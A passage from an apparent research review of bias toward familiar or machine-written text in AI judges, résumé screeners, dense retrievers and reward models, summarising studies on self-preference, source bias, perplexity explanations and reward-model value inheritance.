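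In code, a model's recognition of its own work distinguished biased from unbiased judgments better than perplexity did. Familiarity could still help explain the bias, since a model might recognize its own work partly because it finds the text predictable.

GPT-5 showed the strongest self-preference in the study, but style may have had little to do with it. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. The gap shrank but remained large when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time and used only tests that both had failed. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it may misunderstand it again while grading. It would then approve its own mistakes even if someone rewrote the program in an unfamiliar style. GPT-5 was not among the nine models in the perplexity analysis,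 so the study cannot separate the effect of style from that of repeated misunderstanding.

On HealthBench, the two Llama 4 models overrated their own outputs less often than those of unrelated models, with ratios of 0.80 and 0.71.

### Answers in less common languages

Translation is another way to vary familiarity, because it should not change whether an answer is correct. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. The judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, under instructions to ignore the language. For example, a judge that chose correctly 90% of the time when the correct answer was in English and 70% when it was in Yoruba would favor English by 20 percentage points.

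Most judges favored English answers when the question was in English. When the question was in another language, the results varied. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, almost always favored English. M-Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge text in many languages, almost always favored the language of the question.

Zhou and her colleagues then tested whether perplexity explained these preferences. A correct answer can have high perplexity just because its wording doesn't match the judge's usual style, so they used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the answers in that style and measured perplexity only on the words that carried the content. For M-Prometheus, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity alone accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation.

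They compared that simple model with one that included language:

preference = b₀ + b₁ × difference in log perplexity + effect of the language pair

Taking an answer's language into account improved the predictions, especially for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, but much less for Chinese. Two answers with the same measured perplexity could therefore be judged differently because of their language.

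This is a statistical adjustment, not a comparison of individually matched answers, and it depends on how well the researchers measured perplexity. They acknowledge that measurement errors could exaggerate the separate effect of language. Poor comprehension could also explain the penalty. Two of the judges did little better than chance when the question was in Yoruba or Swahili and both answers were in English, or the reverse. A judge that cannot understand an answer in Yoruba may reject it without any preference for English, though the writer is penalized either way.

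### Résumés written by the judge

Self-preference has practical consequences in hiring, where applicants use language models to write résumés and employers use them to screen the results. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for self-preference using 2,245 résumés from 24 occupational categories, all written by job seekers before language models came into wide use.

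The researchers removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had language models write a replacement based on the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. The models saw only the two summaries when choosing, so the experiment did not test how they would weigh a summary against the jobs and degrees below it.

Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than human-written ones, by 26 to 98 percentage points. After adjusting for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the gap was still 67 to 82 points for the five largest models. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Small models were less biased, with a gap of 28 points for Mistral-7B and about 12 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model. An even smaller Llama model showed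 no self-preference.

These adjustments may not capture everything that makes a summary good. The human summaries ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the researchers told the models to write 32 to 84 words, the range covering the middle half of the human summaries by length. Some human summaries may also have been poor. But most models still preferred their own version when they had only revised the human summary, although the gap was generally smaller. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3-70B also favored their own summaries when human annotators preferred the original. That check used only three annotators per comparison and 30 pairs per annotator.

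The results were much less consistent when a model compared its summary with another model's. Before any adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 28 points, and GPT-4o also favored DeepSeek-V3's, by 39 points. With human judgments as the standard of quality, none of the three models tested showed statistically significant self-preference against another model.

The large gap against human writing may therefore come from a general preference for machine-written prose. Having GPT-4o choose between human summaries and DeepSeek-V3's could test this. Familiarity could explain such a preference if language models assign high probability to one another's writing, but the main analysis did not measure perplexity. If familiarity were the cause, the human summaries would be unusual only to the judge, since they were ordinary among the applicants who wrote them.

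Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. In each run, a model chose four résumés from ten. Each of five candidates had two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the model itself. Versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. These percentages could differ if most applicants, or very few, used the same model as the judge, since exactly half the résumés in the simulation had summaries written by it.

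Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the summary reduced the gap from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3-70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. A majority vote with two small Llama models reduced all three gaps to between 23 and 30 points. Part of that reduction comes from the voting rule itself, so less self-preference does not necessarily mean better judgment. Two additional judges that chose at random would halve the gap, because they would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to the main judge, and agree the other half, deciding the vote at random.

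### The same qualifications in a different form

Chen and Xiao changed the form of whole résumés while keeping the qualifications fixed, whereas Xu and colleagues changed who wrote the summary. When both résumés in a pair were rewritten from bullet points into another form, the six language models changed between 28.5% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 45.6% (Gemma-2-2B) of their decisions. Two older keyword-matching methods changed only 4% to 5%, but they had an advantage because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases from the job description.

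This presentation flip rate measures instability and can miss a penalty entirely. Suppose a model takes ten points off every résumé written in paragraphs. When both candidates switch to paragraphs, both lose ten points, so their order stays the same and the flip rate is zero. But if only one applicant used paragraphs, that applicant would lose ten points relative to everyone else. Conversely, a model that raises and lowers scores at random would have a high flip rate without consistently penalizing any format.

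The figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers compared some equally qualified candidates. A change in scores from 80–80 to 80–79 counts as a changed decision, just like a reversal between a strong and a weak candidate.

The results for individual forms don't follow typicality in any obvious way either. For Qwen2.5-7B, text with document-conversion damage changed the most decisions (47.2%), but AI-polished prose, which is probably among the forms most familiar to a language model, came second at 40.4%. Paragraphs changed 38.0% and padded text 25.2%. Damaged text may lower scores and polished text may raise them, or both changes may make the scores less consistent.

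### Employment gaps and unconventional careers

An unusual career, unlike an unusual writing style, can contain information that an employer cares about. For example, a person who has spent three years away from accounting may have missed rule changes. A lower score includes an atypicality penalty only if the judge lowers it by more than any real difference in suitability justifies.

When asked directly, the ten models in *BiasLab* defended candidates with gaps, but to very different degrees. *BiasLab* presented the claim that these candidates perform as well as others, and the opposite claim, in 12 languages. It converted the answers to a scale from −2 to +2, where positive values favor candidates with gaps. Average scores ranged from +0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2.

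Support was weaker than these averages suggest in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7 Flash. These three models rejected the claim that candidates with gaps perform worse, but on average they did not endorse the claim that such candidates perform equally well. The models' answers can't be compared with a known correct answer, because the researchers knew of no published study that directly established whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired.

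A model's opinion about a group is also poor evidence of how it will score a member of that group. Zhou and her colleagues told model judges to disregard language, but most still favored English answers to English questions. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard authorship, but it kept most of its preference for its own summaries. Roy and colleagues found that the models' decisions often diverged from their stated reasons.

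*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* maps a process in which recruiters write or refine job descriptions, use an AI tool to find matching candidates, and interview them before recommending any to the client. In this kind of map, a bias that enters at one step can affect later steps only if they depend on its result. A language model that reads the whole résumé also reads the employment dates, so they can affect its score and every later step that depends on that score.

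An employer could remove the dates from a résumé before giving it to the model. This would hide most gaps, but it would also hide how long the applicant had held each job and how recent their experience was. A short note explaining time spent caring for a relative, for example, could still reveal a gap.

The résumé experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Chen and Xiao kept each candidate's career history the same across versions, so they cannot show whether gaps or career changes lower scores. A direct test would have to vary that history, which is difficult to do without changing the qualifications. For example, adding an 18-month gap to an accountant's résumé either shortens the accountant's experience or pushes some of it further into the past. One solution is to compare two versions with identical accounting jobs and dates, one with the 18 months left empty and the other with a café job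 in that period. If the café job adds nothing relevant, a consistently lower score for the version with the gap would show a penalty for the gap. A third version could replace the café job with one more common among accountants, such as general office work, to test whether the model also penalizes an unusual career change.

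## Search models that rank machine-written text above human text

Matched pairs are easier to build in search than in hiring, because two passages can answer the same question in different words. Wording can still affect how a search model ranks them. A dense retriever is a language model adapted to turn each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It encodes the documents in advance, encodes each query when it arrives, and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The usual measure is the dot product:

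score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ

With vectors of two numbers, a document at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a query at (0.6, 0.8), and a document at (1, 0) scores 0.6. A document's vector reflects its style as well as its meaning, so two versions of the same passage can get different scores.

### Source bias and Relative Δ

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, introduced the term source bias for a search model's tendency to rank machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. They used SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, and NQ320K, a collection of 109,739 Wikipedia passages. They had the language model Llama 2 rewrite every document without seeing any search queries, then mixed the rewrites with the originals. Annotators checked 50 pairs from each collection and judged the two versions equally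 relevant to the query in 100% of SciFact pairs and 98% of NQ320K pairs.

The researchers measured the bias with

Relative Δ = (M_human − M_machine) / (½ × (M_human + M_machine)) × 100%

M measures ranking quality separately for each source, counting documents from the other source as irrelevant. If only the top result counts, M is the percentage of queries for which that result is a relevant document from the given source. For example, the dense retriever ANCE put a relevant human abstract first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and a relevant machine-written one first for 24.7%. Dividing the difference, −9.4, by the average, 20, gives a Relative Δ of −47%. The scale runs from −200% to +200%, and negative values mean the retriever favors machine text.

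All four dense retrievers favored machine text on both collections, with values from −7% to −52%. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, favored human text on SciFact (+24%) but favored neither when ChatGPT did the rewriting. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of keyword methods as varied.

### The perplexity account

Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that dense retrievers mistake this predictability for relevance. This explanation is similar to the familiarity hypothesis for language-model judges.

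They present the argument as a causal graph. A document's source affects its perplexity, and so does its meaning, since a research paper is harder to predict than a casual conversation. Meaning also determines the document's relevance to the query. A retriever's score should depend only on relevance, but in the graph it also depends on perplexity.

Wang and colleagues varied the perplexity of documents while keeping their meaning nearly constant by having Llama 2 rewrite them at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 in all three collections tested.

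They then estimated the size of the effect with a two-stage regression:

perplexity = β₁ × source + remainder

score = β₂ × predicted perplexity + remainder

Source is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text, and perplexity is measured on a log scale. The first stage isolates the part of perplexity that depends on the source, and the second relates that part to the score. With only two sources, β₂ is in effect the average difference in score divided by the average difference in log perplexity. If machine versions average 0.4 lower in log perplexity and 0.2 points higher in score, β₂ = 0.2 / (−0.4) = −0.5.

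Wang and colleagues made 18 estimates, covering six retrievers and three collections. Sixteen were negative, as the theory predicts, and ten were statistically significant. Their sizes can't be compared between retrievers because each retriever scores on its own scale.

The method assumes that the source affects the score only through perplexity. If Llama 2 also shortens a passage or drops a digression, and those changes raise the retriever's score, the regression attributes the increase to perplexity. A negative β₂ therefore shows that machine versions score higher, but not that perplexity is the reason. The estimates also don't always match the rankings. On TREC-COVID, a collection of biomedical papers, retrievers based on ANCE and RoBERTa ranked machine text well above human text (−34% and −48%), but their β₂ estimates were positive and not significant.

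The theoretical part of the argument explains why a retriever might respond to perplexity at all. Many retrievers start from BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Let L₁ be the loss for that task, which equals the document's log perplexity, and let L₂ be the retrieval loss, which falls as a relevant document's score rises. Under certain conditions, Wang and colleagues prove that

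∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

Here d is the set of vectors for the document's words, K contains only positive numbers, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. So moving d in the direction that increases the document's predictability fastest also raises its score.

The proof assumes that the vectors of a query and a relevant document point in the same direction, that the weights of BERT's word-prediction layer satisfy WWᵀ = I, and that retrieval training preserves the match between that layer and the rest of the model. It also simplifies the prediction layer and covers only retrievers that average their word vectors.

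Wang and colleagues also propose a correction that requires no retraining:

corrected score = score − β₂ × perplexity

With β₂ = −0.5, a human passage with a log perplexity of 2.0 gains 1.0 point and its machine version, at 1.6, gains 0.8, closing the original 0.2-point gap. The researchers estimated β₂ from 128 training examples. On DL19, a general search collection, the correction reduced the TAS-B retriever's bias from −49% to −10%, but it changed ANCE's from −21% to +35%, a larger bias in the opposite direction. Ranking quality usually fell by less than two points, although the BERT retriever lost almost eight on TREC-COVID.

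This result does not prove that perplexity causes source bias, because subtracting any other feature that separates the two sources could also reduce the bias. The correction also raises every document with high perplexity, including garbled ones.

### Preferences before and after supervised training

The retrievers that Dai and colleagues tested had also all been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, therefore tested retrievers before and after such training. Without such relevance labels, a retriever has to learn from automatically constructed pairs. Contriever, for example, learns to match excerpts from the same document.

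The table gives Relative Δ for the top result. In the last two rows, the retriever was trained on the same collection it was tested on.

| Training after the unsupervised stage | Contriever, SciFact | Contriever, NQ320K | E5, SciFact | E5, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9% | +17.7% | −117.2% | +51.0% |
| MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% | −37.7% | −17.2% |
| Human-written text | −16.5% | +96.4% | −10.0% | +43.7% |
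| Machine rewrites | −57.1% | −49.7% | −16.7% | −5.7% |

Contriever favored human text before supervised training on MS MARCO and machine text afterward. E5, another retriever, initially favored human text strongly on one collection and machine text strongly on the other. Both results are inconsistent with the idea that every dense retriever acquires a preference for machine text in pretraining.

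Xion and Nejdl's results are less uniform than their conclusion that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine text. They also tested two versions of a retriever called AugTriever, bringing the total to eight comparisons across the two collections. After MS MARCO training, seven of the eight favored machine text, but only five had moved in that direction. The other three already favored machine text before training, with scores below −90%, and training weakened or reversed that preference.

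The training also badly damaged the AugTriever models, cutting the share of SciFact queries with a relevant document ranked first from about 46% to under 10%. Relative Δ can exaggerate differences at such low levels. One version ranked a relevant human abstract first for 3.0% of queries and a machine-written one first for 6.7%, a difference of 3.7 percentage points but a relative Δ of about −76%. Contriever provides better evidence because it remained a capable retriever.

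To test the perplexity account directly, Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's word-prediction layer to each retriever and calculated how predictable each passage was to the retriever itself. They then counted how often the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher relevance score. If predictability drove the preference, this should happen in well over half of pairs, but the rate was close to 50% or below it. For Contriever on SciFact, it was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterwards. The second figure is stronger evidence against the perplexity account, because Contriever favored machine text by then.

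### How relevance labels teach shortcuts

A third account starts with the labels. During supervised training, a retriever learns to score passages marked relevant (positives) above other passages (negatives). If the positives are also better written on average, good writing helps to tell them apart, and the retriever may learn to reward it. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, show that the best possible score for a given query has the form

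score = log [P₊(meaning) / P₋(meaning)] + log [P₊(style | meaning) / P₋(style | meaning)] + constant

where P₊ and P₋ are probabilities among positives and negatives. Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of positives and 40% of negatives use polished prose. A polished passage then gets log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 from the style term, and a rougher one gets log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The rougher passage loses 0.81 points for its style, even if it answers the query equally well.

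In MS MARCO, the perplexity of passages labeled relevant was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the rest of the collection. The perplexity of machine rewrites was 0.27 standard deviations lower than that of the human originals. However, the formula requires comparing texts with the same meaning, which the first comparison does not do. The rest of the collection may also include relevant passages that nobody labeled.

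In most collections, the average vector shift from a human passage to its machine version pointed in a similar direction to the shift from a negative passage to a positive one. A retriever that has learned to favor positives would therefore tend to favor machine text too.

Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. They scored each retriever by subtracting the machine-written share of its top five results from the human-written share, giving more weight to higher positions. Scores run from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on every collection, while the other eight had mixed preferences. When the researchers trained three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, these favored machine text in 38 of 42 retriever-collection pairs, up from 16 before the training.

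Length could explain part of this preference, since the machine versions were usually shorter. Fayyaz et al. (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that surface features can overwhelm content. When several biases toward such features combined, retrievers picked the document containing the answer over an artificial one without it less than 10% of the time. To account for length, Huang and colleagues had another model write versions longer than the human originals. The five label-trained retrievers still favored machine text in 64 of 70 results, although often by a much smaller margin.

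Their most direct test changed only the negatives. Usually, each query's negatives include a passage that a search method finds in the whole collection, and that passage may be less polished than the positives. In the test, every negative was instead a passage marked relevant to another query, and so a positive for that query. Polish therefore no longer helped to distinguish positives from negatives.

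BERT retrievers trained the usual way had an average bias of −0.097, compared with −0.023 with the alternative training. Opposite preferences can cancel out in these averages, but the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, also fell by about half, from 0.099 to 0.050. Ranking quality fell slightly, from 0.493 to 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Negatives from the whole collection are also harder to distinguish from the right answer, which could have caused the difference. To test this, the researchers searched for difficult negatives only among passages marked relevant to other queries. The average was again −0.023, so difficulty alone does not explain the bias.

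Labels from the same source can lead to different preferences, though. A retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, favored machine text on all 14 collections in the study by Huang and colleagues, with an average of −0.263. But when Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on NQ320K, all of them favored human text on that collection. One possible reason is that these retrievers were trained and tested on the same collection, so they may have learned the human wording of some of the passages they later ranked. The choice of negatives may also have differed.

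### Pretraining, labels and different measures of perplexity

These experiments are evidence that pretraining alone does not explain the preference for machine text. The proof by Wang and colleagues does not involve human labels, and Contriever averages its word vectors, as the proof requires. Contriever should therefore rank machine text higher even before supervised training, but at that stage it ranked human text higher on both SciFact and NQ320K. Wang and colleagues tested Contriever only after it had been trained on MS MARCO, so they could not have seen this.

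Source bias does not require training on labels either, since E5 strongly favored machine text on SciFact without it. Labels seem to make the preference more consistent across collections. Pretraining may still matter by giving the model a representation of fluency that it then learns to use when trained on labels.

The studies also used different models to measure perplexity. Wang and colleagues used an unmodified BERT, Xion and Nejdl used each retriever's own encoder with BERT's prediction layer attached, and Huang and colleagues used Llama 3. Machine text can be more predictable to BERT or Llama 3 without being more predictable to the retriever, so the near-chance agreement that Xion and Nejdl found does not rule out a link between BERT's perplexity and a retriever's scores.

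Their measure may also be unreliable, because retrieval training can change the encoder until BERT's prediction layer no longer fits it. That would push agreement toward 50% whatever the cause of the bias. But the perplexity account's proof assumes that the layer still fits, so anyone who explains the near-chance result this way can't also rely on the proof. Wang and colleagues found that retrievers predicted words fairly well with the layer attached, which supports their assumption and makes the near-chance result harder to dismiss.

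Even a real effect of perplexity could be hard to detect when comparing two documents. Across 57.6 million query–document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between Llama 3's perplexity and the scores of label-trained retrievers. If both were normally distributed, a correlation of −0.03 would mean that the document with lower perplexity scored higher in about 51% of random pairs of documents. Differences in relevance between those documents hide much of any effect of style, so if perplexity matters, the pattern should be clearer between matched versions of the same text.

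Perplexity probably accounts for only part of retrievers' bias toward machine-written text. Huang and colleagues compared the perplexity correction with their own, which removes the average human-to-machine shift from each passage's vector. Across five retrievers and five collections, the perplexity correction left about 65% of the original bias and theirs left 51%. Their method has an advantage because it directly uses the difference between human and machine text, whatever that difference consists of.

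A better test of perplexity would use several human-written versions of each passage, equal in content and length but differing in how predictable they are to BERT, Llama 3 and the retriever itself. It would also show whether the bias affects people with unusual writing styles when their text is not competing with machine text. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it does. Retrievers trained on relevance labels learned to prefer some documents regardless of the query, and documents that scored low on this preference were harder to find even when relevant. A low score may reflect poor writing as well as unusual writing, so this finding alone does not show that retrievers penalize atypical text.

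## Reward models that favor frequent words and familiar styles

Like dense retrievers, most reward models start as language models and then learn from human or AI choices. Either stage could teach them to favor typical text.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such preferences in single-token answers. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. Nine of the ten models ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard.

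The researchers then tested whether a word's score rose with the logarithm of its frequency in English. The table shows how many of the ten models had a statistically significant positive slope.

| Question | Frequency alone | Adjusted for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Best" thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest" thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst" thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The adjustment matters because positive words may be more common in English than negative ones, so common words could score well as the "best" thing just because they are pleasant. To rule this out, the researchers added each word's sentiment to the regression, using expert ratings of how positive or negative the word is. The adjusted slope compares common and rare words that are equally pleasant.

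For "best", sentiment may explain most of the original result, since only two models still had a significant slope after the adjustment for sentiment. The "worst" question gives better evidence of a frequency effect. Pleasant words are bad answers to that question, so if common words are more pleasant, they should score lower. But they scored higher in seven models before the adjustment and in eight after it. These counts are a coarse measure, because the adjusted regression can use only words with a sentiment rating, and a slope can lose significance with fewer words even if it doesn't get smaller.

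Two equally pleasant words may not be equally good answers. "Love" may be a better answer than "felicity" because more people understand it, and frequent words may name things that matter more to people. Human rankings would be a better control than pleasantness. The same study used 1.8 million comparisons from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The models' rankings agreed only moderately with the visitors' (average Kendall's τ of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Comparing the models' scores for things that visitors rank equally but that differ in frequency would come closer to a matched-pair test.

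The frequency effect is also only a tendency. One Gemma-based model ranked "felicity" above "love" when both were in lowercase. It also gave a high score to "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own. Familiar terms can score badly, too. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" around 203rd of more than 7,000 items, but the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content led the models to associate identity terms with unsafe responses.

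Single-word answers reveal little about how reward models score ordinary chatbot responses, because developers train the models on full responses and a lone token is an unusual input. The test also cannot show whether common phrasing or a conventional argument raises a score. When the researchers searched for longer high-scoring answers by repeatedly swapping tokens, many of the results were ungrammatical and contained emoji, unlike typical prose.

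### From language model to reward model

Scoring a response requires understanding both the prompt and the answer. Developers therefore usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a large language model, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains. The language model turns the text it has read into a vector h. Its last layer uses h to score every possible next word, and a reward model has a layer that produces a single number instead:

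next-word score for word v = u_v · h

reward = w · h

Here u_v and w are lists of learned numbers. Training on preferences with the Bradley–Terry model adjusts w and usually the rest of the network, but the network starts with what it learned from predicting text.

Language models learn a good deal about frequency from their training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens, then had the models choose the more popular of two items and built rankings from the choices. For the larger model, these rankings had an average correlation of 0.80 with the counts. However, frequency is an obvious cue for judging popularity, while a reward model is supposed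 to judge quality.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that information about an answer's probability leaks into the scores. The link would have to be indirect, because the model uses the vector h after an answer to predict what comes next, not the answer itself. It calculates the answer's probability one step earlier, but later steps can use the vectors from that step. Preference training could preserve or create a connection between this information and the reward.

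A reward model could also learn to favor common words from its preference data, whatever language model it starts from, if raters tend to choose typical responses. The positive typicality weights estimated by Zhang and colleagues suggest that they do. Separating the two explanations requires changing the base model while keeping the preference data fixed.

For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models, using two sets of preference data, and compared how they ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its family, slightly higher than other reward models did. Because all of them ranked the same answers, differences in quality alone cannot explain the result. The tendency remained among reward models trained on the same preference data. Reward models trained on preferences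 collected for the Tulu models also favored Tulu's answers more strongly.

### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined what else a reward model keeps from its base model. They used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family"). In answers to questions about the best thing ever, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did.

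Many of these existing reward models differed in more than their base model, so the researchers trained new ones from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stabilized without closing.

More training data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In runs of different sizes, it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training. Two reward models from other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

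To trace the gap to the base models, Christian, Thompson and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. At the best solution of the preference-tuning objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence), moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain. The quantity r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] must therefore be the same for every response y to a prompt x. Rearranging gives

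r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. The formula applies to almost any two language models, even if nobody tuned one to produce the other. With Gemma as π_ref and Llama as π, it gives the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.02 and "Love" 0.5, while Llama gives them 0.2 and 0.05. With β = 1 and the constant left out, "Freedom" gets log(0.2/0.02) = 2.3 and "Love" gets −2.3. The raw formula has a practical flaw, however. A meaningless token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion would get 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

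weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second. In the example, "Freedom" now gets 0.25, "Love" gets −0.63 and the meaningless token gets almost nothing.

With the models' real probabilities, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models. The reward models' values therefore differ in the same way as their base models' word probabilities.

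Inheriting a base model's values differs from preferring frequent text, though. "Love" and "freedom" are both common words. Most models also scored common words higher whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing, but the value gap reversed when it asked for the worst thing, with Llama-based reward models ranking communion words higher than Gemma-based ones did.

Word frequency cannot explain that reversal, because it is the same whatever the question. But the probability a base model assigns to a word as an answer does depend on the question, and these probabilities also reversed. Inheritance could therefore involve typicality in this narrower sense. Alternatively, the base model's associations might separately shape its word probabilities and the reward model's scores. One test is whether, among communion words alone, those to which the base model assigns higher probability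 also get higher rewards.

It is unclear whether base models share a preference for predictable text that a reward model could inherit. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of seven-billion-parameter models through training and had each version choose the better of two short stories. The OLMo-2 base model favored the more predictable story by about two percentage points for an average pair. Mistral-7B, the base of the other family, slightly favored the less predictable story, but the effect was not significant.

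Later training, including training on preferences, did not detectably push either family toward predictable stories. Any such shift was at most 2.7 percentage points for an average pair, at 95% confidence. The experiment limits the inheritance account but does not refute it, because the models acted as judges without a reward layer and the stories were not matched for quality.

### Style relative to a panel of models

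*One Bias After Another* tested full-length responses. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated a response's log-likelihood per byte of text, s_m, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s for the other models

A positive Δs means that the response is more predictable under model m than under the other models. If the log-likelihood per byte is −0.5 under model m and the median for the others is −0.6, Δs is +0.1. The researchers correlated Δs with the scores of five reward models on 4,800 responses, two for each of 2,400 prompts.

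The correlations were weak on average, with absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12. The square of a rank correlation roughly measures the variance it accounts for, so a given model's style accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average. For some models, the researchers put the figure at 4–16%. The table shows the correlations for a few styles.

| Reward model | Style of Qwen2.5-7B | Style of its own base model | Lowest correlation |
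|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.27 | +0.11 | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.24 | +0.06 | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5 0.5B) |
| DeBERTa | +0.18 | not tested | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

Inheritance from the base model does not explain this pattern well. Text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B had the highest correlation for every reward model, including the three outside the Qwen family. The smallest Skywork model gave slightly lower scores to text in its own base model's style. Shared preference data could explain why the reward models agree, if the data contain many responses in a similar style.

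The study did not control for response quality, which could also explain part of the pattern. Responses that are especially predictable to Qwen2.5-7B may be better than those that are especially predictable to older models such as Llama 2. The correlations also combine responses to different prompts, whose rewards are not directly comparable. If one model is especially good at predicting code, and responses to prompts about code tend to get higher rewards, that model's style will appear to raise the reward.

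The same researchers showed how much this can matter when they studied length. The average absolute correlation between reward and length was 0.32 across all prompts, but only 0.10 among responses to the same prompt.

Because Δs compares a model's log-likelihood with that of the other models, the test also cannot detect a penalty for text that is improbable under every model. A strangely spelled poem might have a log-likelihood per byte of −1.5 under one model and a median of −1.6 under the others. Its Δs would be +0.1, the same as for the ordinary response above.

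Tests on matched pairs in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) produced a counterexample to that penalty. Language models rewrote responses so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. The reward model tested was Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. In answers about politics, adding spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 points on average, but putting three spaces between words raised it by 0.41. A language model that judged the same pairs almost always preferred normal spacing. The reward model also preferred extra spaces in many other conversational topics, though not all.

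This reward model does not penalize triple spacing, which is highly unusual and makes a response no better, so it does not penalize every departure from the norm. It does penalize spelling mistakes, but that may be because they lower the quality of a response. Neither result shows how the model would score a nonstandard dialect, which has different grammar and vocabulary but is not an error.

### Small correlations and strong selection

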